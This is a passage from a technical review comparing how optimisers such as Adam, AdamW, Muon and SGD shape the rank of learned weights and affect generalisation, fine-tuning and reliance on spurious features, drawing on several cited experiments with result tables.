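| AdamW with warm-up | 3.396 |
| Strong directions only, best threshold | 3.425 |
| Momentum scaled as a whole | 3.591 |

The version with the best threshold for weak directions nearly matched Muon, although those directions made up at most 13% of the momentum's squared size. Weak directions in the gradient evidently carry useful signal, and Muon benefits from making them large enough to train on.

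The rank of the weights did not track the loss. AdamW greatly reduced the effective rank of its weights and still performed well. The versions that amplified weak directions kept about as much rank as Muon, but one of them performed slightly worse than AdamW. Some of AdamW's low rank also reflects incomplete growth, because the model's output matrices start at exactly zero and their rank was still rising under AdamW when training stopped. Goyal and Ramkumar attribute this to the bounded size of AdamW's steps, which build up a matrix gradually, whereas a single Muon step can produce a full-rank matrix.

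Andriianov and colleagues deliberately reduced the rank with spectral weight decay, which subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value at each step and so shrinks weak modes by the largest proportion. With Adam, a strong setting cut the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by only 1.1%. With Muon, the loss rose steeply when the rank was reduced substantially. This suggests that models trained with Muon use their weaker modes, but it could also mean that this kind of decay conflicts with Muon's updates, which push all modes equally.

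### Switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning

The structure an optimiser leaves in the weights can affect later fine-tuning, even when two models score the same. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned both of their NanoChat models on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia text, with each optimiser at its best learning rate. The table gives perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of perplexity before.

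| Fine-tuning method | Model pretrained with Muon | Model pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all weights can change, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser gives the better result in both columns. The best learning rate is also lower with the other optimiser, so the model tolerates less change. Rank-8 LoRA shrinks the gap between the optimisers from 0.023 to 0.014 for the Muon model and from 0.009 to 0.002 for the Adam model.

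The effect was larger in Llama 2 7B, which Meta pretrained with Adam. After full fine-tuning on maths problems, the model solved 61.7% of the test questions with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, both optimisers reached about 59.6%, a gain of about two points for Muon and a loss of about two points for Adam.

Qu and colleagues argue that the second optimiser disrupts structure that the first one built, and that LoRA limits the damage by limiting the change. The experiments support the claim about LoRA better than the claim about disruption. Nobody varied the stable rank of a pretrained model while holding its pretraining optimiser fixed, so the mismatch may come from some other difference between the two models.

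### Why Adam's rank is high in one setting and low in the other

The contradiction arises partly because the studies compare Adam with different optimisers. In most of the matrix experiments, Adam finds higher-rank solutions than gradient descent. In language models, AdamW finds lower-rank solutions than Muon, and few studies include SGD because it trains GPT-style models poorly. Both results would hold if the order from lowest to highest rank were SGD, Adam, Muon. Singh's small transformer fits this order, as the change in its query-key product had a higher effective rank under Adam than under SGD.

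Image models fit this pattern less well. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained the vision transformer ViT-S on ImageNet for 300 epochs, tuning the learning rate and schedule separately for each optimiser. The effective rank of the squares for the activations, averaged over 12 layers, was 1.86 for Adam, 3.39 for SGD and 6.88 for Muon. SGD was therefore above Adam on average, and in layers 7 to 10 it was also above Muon. They trained GPT-2 only with Adam and Muon, and the averages were 11.1 for Adam and 16.0 for Muon.

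The very low values for images may be partly due to the formula, which doesn't subtract the average activation, so any component that all images share counts as one dominant mode. Activations also pass through many nonlinear layers, so the optimisers needn't fall in the same order for activations as for weights. For weights, Goyal and Ramkumar did include SGD with momentum, in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. SGD with momentum produced final weight matrices with much more unequal singular values than Muon or the versions that orthogonalised only the strong directions.

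SGD's place in the order also depends on the learning rate. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compared optimisers on grokking, where a model begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. SGD with momentum at a learning rate of 10 matched gradient descent at 100 to every printed digit, and AdamW with ε = 10⁻⁶ closely matched gradient descent at 1,000. The optimisers in each pair had the same effective learning rate and matching weight decay, so the choice of optimiser made little difference there beyond setting the training speed. None of these comparisons include RMSProp or Adagrad, so the evidence on the rank of their solutions still comes from the matrix problems.

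The reversal between Adam and Muon remains, and the choice of comparison can't explain it. Differences between the targets probably explain much of it. Singh's matrix had exactly three modes, so an optimiser that quickly learns every supported mode and removes the rest ends at rank 3. Language has many weak but real patterns. Under the growth laws, Muon learns weak modes as fast as strong ones, at least with large batches, so its rank should increase with the number of weak modes in the data. Goyal and Ramkumar's results for weak directions suggest the same.

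Ruan and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer classifier. Each class has one feature of its own and one that it shares with a group of similar classes. In each input, the class's own feature is at least as strong as the shared one. But the shared feature appears in every class of its group, so across the data the shared features form a few strong modes, and the differences between classes within a group form many weaker ones. The researchers compare gradient descent, Adam and Muon at the same training loss, without momentum and with infinitely small steps. Muon strengthens the two kinds of feature more evenly than the other two optimisers, and the classifier it trains has outputs with a higher effective rank.

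Whether an effective rank counts as high or low depends on the initialisation. When training starts near zero, the optimiser builds up the rank, and Adam adds modes that gradient descent would have held back. When training starts from random weights of ordinary size, the effective rank begins at around 80% of its maximum, and training mostly lowers it by adding strong modes. An effective rank of 14 is a failure when the target has rank 3, but it would count as a collapse in a trained 768×768 weight matrix. The rank of the weight change excludes the initial weights, so it is the closest counterpart of the matrix experiments, but among these comparisons only Singh reports it.

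Matrix experiments also measure the product of the factors, while most network studies measure each weight matrix separately. The product of two high-rank matrices can have low rank if their directions with large singular values don't line up.

Weight decay is too weak to explain AdamW's low rank in at least two of these studies, although it favours low rank in products of weights and was absent from the matrix experiments. In the model of Beneventano and colleagues, the learning rate was at most 6×10⁻⁴ and the decay 0.01, so over 5,000 steps decay alone would shrink AdamW's weights by at most 3%. In the main AdamW runs of Jha and Reagen, it would shrink them by about 15%. Their Muon runs used the same decay coefficient with a learning rate nearly seven times as high, so decay probably had a stronger effect under Muon, which still kept the higher rank.

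Decay does matter for the activations of some image classifiers. Late in training, the final-layer activations of each class can shrink to a single point, a pattern called neural collapse. With ten classes, the activations minus their average then have rank at most 9. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that this happens under Adam with an L2 penalty but not under AdamW, whose decay bypasses Adam's gradient rescaling. In experiments that mixed the two kinds of decay while keeping the total coefficient at 0.0005, the proportion of each determined whether the activations collapsed, while validation accuracy stayed about the same.

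## Test performance: when a weaker low-rank bias hurts and when it helps

Two optimisers can produce networks with very different ranks and the same accuracy, so we can't tell from rank alone which model will predict better. That depends on which patterns in the training data also hold for new data. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, while Adam and Muon pick up weak ones early, which can help if the weak patterns hold for new data and hurt if they don't.

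### The 2017 case against adaptive optimisers

The belief that Adam generalises worse than SGD owes much to Wilson and colleagues, who constructed a classification problem in which adaptive methods fail. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with +1 slightly more common. The first feature equals the label and is the only one that helps on new data. The next two features are always 1. Each remaining feature is 1 for a single example and 0 for all others. A positive example has one such feature, and a negative example has five.

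The problem meets the condition from the background section, so Adagrad, RMSProp and Adam, started from zero, end with weights of equal size. That size is 1/4 here, because a positive training example then scores (1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1 and a negative one scores (−1 + 2 − 5)/4 = −1. A new example's private features have no learned weight, so it scores 3/4 if it is positive and 1/4 if it is negative. The model therefore labels every new example positive, and its error rate is the share of negative examples, which can be arbitrarily close to half.

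Gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. For 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, that fit has a weight of 0.97 on the first feature and 0.013 on each of the two constant features. New positive examples score 0.99 and new negative ones score −0.94, so all of them are classified correctly.

The adaptive methods fail because they give a feature that occurs once as much weight as a feature that occurs in every example. Duchi and colleagues designed Adagrad to pick up rare features, which helps only if those features are informative. The model has a single output, so its weight matrix has rank 1 under every optimiser, but spreading weight over many weak features is analogous to spreading strength over many weak modes in a model with several outputs.

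Wilson and colleagues also trained real networks. On CIFAR-10 images, the best adaptive method, RMSProp, had a test error of 9.60%, against 7.65% for SGD. The gaps on text were often smaller. In a character-level model of *War and Peace*, SGD had the lowest test loss, with RMSProp close behind. For one of two sentence parsers, the best development scores were 91.24 for SGD and 91.11 for Adam. For the other, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on the development data.

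They tuned the learning rate and its decay for each method and left the other settings, including ε, at their defaults. This limits what the comparison shows about Adam in general. When the gradients are well below ε, Adam is gradient descent with momentum, so a search that includes ε can bring Adam close to SGD on problems where SGD is better. They also chose the CIFAR-10 settings by lowest training loss, because there was no development set. Choosing settings this way favoured gradient descent on Singh's hyperspectral images.

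Adam has done better in later benchmarks. Singh found in experiments that Adam recovers matrices poorly, but acknowledges that a properly tuned Adam is hard to beat at equal budgets, citing benchmarks from 2021 and 2023. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2025 comparisons of language-model pretraining in which well-tuned variants of Adam remain highly competitive.

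### Digits with a telltale pixel

An average score can hide which patterns a model relies on. To reveal these patterns, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each training image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The pixel's position gives away the digit, so a network can use either the handwriting or the pixel. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD and with Muon, tuning the learning rate for each, then tested it on images without the pixel and on images whose pixel pointed to the wrong digit.

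The SGD network relied on the handwriting alone for much longer. At the end of training, when the two clues disagreed, it followed the handwriting more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Both networks had learned both clues, since a linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could recover either one. The optimiser had changed how much each clue affected the output.

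The better optimiser also depended on the pixel's brightness. SGD reached the higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel when the pixel was faint, and Muon did when it was bright. The growth laws for a two-factor product may explain this. Suppose the handwriting is a mode with target strength 1, the pixel is a mode with target strength 0.5 (faint) or 2 (bright), and both start at 10⁻⁶. The table gives their strengths when the stronger mode is halfway to its target.

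| | Faint pixel: handwriting | Faint pixel: pixel | Bright pixel: handwriting | Bright pixel: pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Muon, full batch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

At first, gradient descent learns almost only the stronger clue, so a misleading pixel does less harm when it is faint than when it is bright. Muon learns both clues together, so the pixel's brightness matters less.

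Adam also did worse than SGD at the standard brightness. When only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel, SGD again did better with faint pixels, but its performance fell more than Adam's and Muon's as the pixel got brighter. These comparisons use the best point in each run. Finding that point requires test images that lack the pixel or carry a misleading one, so the comparisons show what early stopping could achieve with such images available.

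### Seven sources and one hidden layer

Another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues connects generalisation directly to rank. A linear network receives one of four numbers and must output the corresponding vector. The number can come from any of seven sources, each with its own code for the four numbers, and the answer can go to any of seven outputs. Each source has its own encoder and each output has its own decoder, and all of them share a 64×64 hidden layer. During training, source j appears only with outputs j and j + 1 (source 7 with outputs 7 and 1), so the network sees 14 of the 49 source-output pairs.

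This is a matrix completion problem. Stacking all the sources and outputs gives a 49×28 matrix made of 49 blocks, one for each source-output pair, and training reveals 14 of them. The revealed blocks contain 392 entries, while a rank-4 matrix of this shape has 4 × (49 + 28 − 4) = 292 degrees of freedom. Every revealed block has rank 4, and the revealed pairs form a circle in which each shares a source or an output with the next. Exactly one rank-4 matrix therefore fits the revealed blocks, and it gives the right answer for the 35 unseen pairs.

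SGD found this solution. The network's hidden layer had approximately rank 4, and it gave correct outputs for pairs it had never seen. Spectral descent, which is Muon without momentum and with an exact singular value decomposition, also fitted the training pairs perfectly, but its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank and its outputs for the unseen pairs were wrong. Both runs had converged, so longer training wouldn't have helped.

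A hidden direction shared by every source gets a gradient from every training pair, while a direction dedicated to one pair gets a gradient only from that pair. Under gradient descent, the shared directions therefore grow much faster and fit the data before the dedicated ones have grown. Spectral descent takes steps of equal size in all directions, so the shared directions don't grow faster.

The same group looked for this effect in a small transformer trained to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. They trained it on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested it on −2. With SGD, the model predicted the unseen skip nearly as well as skip 2, and relied mostly on one attention head. With Muon, it predicted the unseen skip poorly. Models trained with Adam and AdamW also seemed not to learn the shared structure.

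This result came from a transformer with only attention layers, trained on a squared loss. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to the cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or added feed-forward blocks, all of which standard language models use. The seven-source experiment is stronger evidence that losing the low-rank bias can worsen generalisation, because its correct solution is known and has the lowest rank.

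### When the target is only roughly low-rank

Few real matrices have an exact low rank. Singh varied how far the target was from it, using

X = √(1 − τ²)·X₃ + τ·E,

where X₃ has rank 3 and E is a dense tail that shares no row or column directions with X₃. The tail holds a share τ² of the target's squared size, which Singh calls its energy. At τ = 0, Muon recovered the target better than gradient descent. The two were level at τ ≈ 0.2, where the tail holds about 4% of the energy, and beyond that gradient descent was better. The 95% interval from ten seeds runs from 0.15 to 0.25, or roughly 2% to 6% of the energy. Adam had the highest error of the three at every value of τ.

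A rough calculation shows why a small tail affects Muon so much. On a 40×40 target with τ = 0.2, each of the three strong modes has strength 0.57 if they are equal, and each tail mode has strength 0.03 if the tail is spread evenly over the other 37 directions. With every entry known, Muon would finish the tail modes in a quarter of the time it needs for the strong ones, because its finishing time is proportional to the square root of the strength. Under gradient descent starting from 10⁻⁶, the tail modes would barely have doubled by the time the strong ones reached half their final strength.

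Learning the tail early hurts here because the data don't determine it. The sensing problem has 462 measurements for 1,600 unknown entries, enough to identify three modes but far too few for forty. A model that fits the tail's effect on the measurements will therefore mostly put strength in the wrong directions. A model that recovered X₃ perfectly and ignored the tail would have an error of τ, which is 0.2 at the crossing point. So Muon's lead depends on the target having few modes, or on having enough data to learn all of them.

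### When the weak patterns are the ones that matter

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, argue that gradient descent's preference for strong patterns is often a disadvantage. They studied two-dimensional points with the positive class in two clusters on the right, one high and one low, and the negative class in one cluster on the left. The best boundary between the classes is bent. They trained only the hidden weights of a small ReLU network.

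Gradient descent turns every hidden neuron towards the horizontal axis, so the network predicts from the sign of x₁ alone and its boundary is a straight line. Under sign descent, both weights of a neuron change in equal-sized steps. The neurons that push the output towards the positive class split evenly between the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). For those that push it towards the negative class, the vertical weight alternately rises and falls, so they end up along (−1, 0). With a quarter of the neurons in each diagonal direction and half along (−1, 0), the output near the boundary is proportional to 3x₁ + |x₂|, which gives a bent boundary close to the best one.

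On these points the gain in test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The gains were much larger in tests where an easy clue is unreliable:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, colours swapped at test time | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a photo, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Same, after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Boolean inputs with one simple misleading feature | 89.6% | 97.9% |

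In the second test, each image shows a 0 or 1 above a photo of a car or a truck. The photo always matches the label, but the digit matches it in only 95% of the training images. The groups separate images where digit and photo agree from images where they disagree, and the worst group is the one on which the model does worst. SGD failed almost completely on the worst group, and Adam did little better until the researchers refitted the last layer.

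SGD relies on the strongest clue both in these results and in the pixel experiment. That clue was the handwriting when the telltale pixel was faint, and the digit or coloured patch in the table. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards simple solutions can help on test data that resemble the training data.

Rare categories are another case where weak modes carry information. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues analysed a linear classifier trained with a squared loss. Each class corresponds to one mode, and rarer classes have weaker modes. In one of their examples, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. When the most common class has reached half its final strength, the rarest has reached 30% of its own under gradient descent and 65% under spectral descent. Both optimisers end at the same solution, so spectral descent has an advantage only if training stops early.

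In experiments on unbalanced data, Muon did better than SGD on the rare groups in coloured digits, in CIFAR images with 20 times as many examples of some classes as of others, and in fine-tuning a text classifier. But Adam beat Muon on the text task, and on a set of celebrity photos the two performed about equally when fine-tuning ran long enough. A small language model trained on children's stories learned both rare and frequent words faster with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

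Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared Muon and Adam on a task that requires recalling facts, some of which appear often in training and some rarely. Both learned the frequent facts, and Muon was better on the rare ones. They also trained a 160-million-parameter language model with Muon on some weight matrices and Adam on the rest:

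| Weights trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key weights | 3.893 |
| Value, output and feed-forward weights | 3.586 |
| All attention and feed-forward weights | 3.565 |

Nearly all of Muon's gain came from the value, output and feed-forward weights, which earlier research identifies as where a transformer stores associations between facts. The query and key weights contributed little. If they benefit from a low-rank bias, as the circle task weakly suggests, they could be trained differently without losing much of Muon's gain, though these experiments didn't test that.

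Whether learning weak modes early improves test performance seems to depend on whether the data determine those modes. Language models train on billions of words, so even a rare fact can recur often enough to learn, while Singh had too few measurements to determine the tail. Beneventano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their small text and image models.

### A rotation of six degrees

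Adam's advantage on the clustered points also depends on how the data is oriented. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, rotated the same kind of data by π/32 (5.6 degrees). Gradient descent's straight boundary rotated with the data. Adam and sign descent lost their bent boundary and ended with the straight line x₁ = −x₂, which classified worse than gradient descent's boundary.

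The clusters' positions probably explain this. Before the rotation, the two positive clusters are centred at (2.66, 1.15) and (2.66, −1.15), so their vertical pushes on a neuron that responds to both cancel. After the rotation, the vertical coordinates are 1.40 and −0.88, which leaves a small upward push. Gradient descent tilts the neuron slightly, in proportion to that push. Sign descent makes the vertical step as large as the horizontal one, so the neuron ends up on the diagonal, 39 degrees from the direction between the two class centres.

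DePavia and colleagues prove that for every rotation that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, sign descent ends on that same line in some version of this problem. The experiment at 5.6 degrees falls outside the theorem's assumptions but showed the same behaviour with both Adam and sign descent. Unlike the random factors in Singh's sensing test, these data have preferred axes, and Adam's result depends on whether the coordinates match them.

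Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 3 moved Adam towards gradient descent, as the growth laws predict. This improved the boundary on data rotated by 5.6 degrees but removed the bend on unrotated data. The researchers recovered the bent boundary at any angle by sampling gradients at random weights, using the main directions of those gradients as new coordinates, and running Adam in those coordinates. This also needed ε = 3. Adam's "richer" solutions in this problem therefore depend on ε, which most people never change, and on the choice of axes, which they may not know they have made.

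### Low rank as a requirement

In both these tests and the matrix experiments, the solution depended on settings that don't appear in the loss. Gradient descent's solution can change with the learning rate, Adam's with ε, β₁ and the coordinates, and Muon's with the batch size. Engineers usually choose these settings for speed or stability, so they can change the model's rank without intending to, for example by raising the batch size to use more hardware.

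If an application needs a low-rank matrix, for instance to save memory or fill in missing entries, it is safer to build that requirement into the model or the loss than to rely on the optimiser. Giving the factors few columns sets a hard upper limit on the rank, while an explicit penalty such as Zhao's ratio lowers the rank by an amount that depends on the data. One can choose the number of columns or the penalty strength by testing on held-out entries.

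Singh suggests scalar-Adam for people who want both adaptive steps and the solution gradient descent finds, but the two methods reach the same solution only when the steps are very small.

Capping the rank doesn't reproduce all the effects of learning in sequence. When Dragutinović and colleagues narrowed the attention heads from 12 dimensions to 8 or 4 in the circle task, models trained with SGD struggled to generalise to the unseen skip. Weight decay of up to 0.2 didn't help models trained with Muon either. A model trained with AdamW learned the unseen skip better when its weights were switched on gradually, one head after another and one row at a time within a head, although the success of this method varied a lot with the learning rate. For this kind of generalisation, the order of learning may matter more than the final rank.

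If low rank isn't imposed, the rank has to be checked, and the most informative matrix to check is the product of the factors or its change since initialisation. Low rank doesn't prove that a solution is good, as the signum result in Singh's sensing test shows. It is better to test the behaviour of interest directly, for example on the pairs left out of training in the seven-source problem or on the digits with a misleading pixel.

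If a well-tuned Adam generalises well, there seems to be little need to worry about its low-rank bias when the goal is average accuracy on data like the training data. These experiments don't show that SGD or a lower rank would improve today's language models, and the comparisons with Muon mostly suggest that keeping more weak modes helps them. Tuning also works partly by changing the bias, because some of the settings being tuned affect it.

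But a hyperparameter search can only correct what its validation score measures. In the set of digits above photos, a model that reads only the digit is right on 95% of images like its training images, but wrong on every image where the digit indicates the wrong label. When Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models and chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, SGD, Adam, Shampoo and Muon had about equal average accuracy but differed on the worst group.
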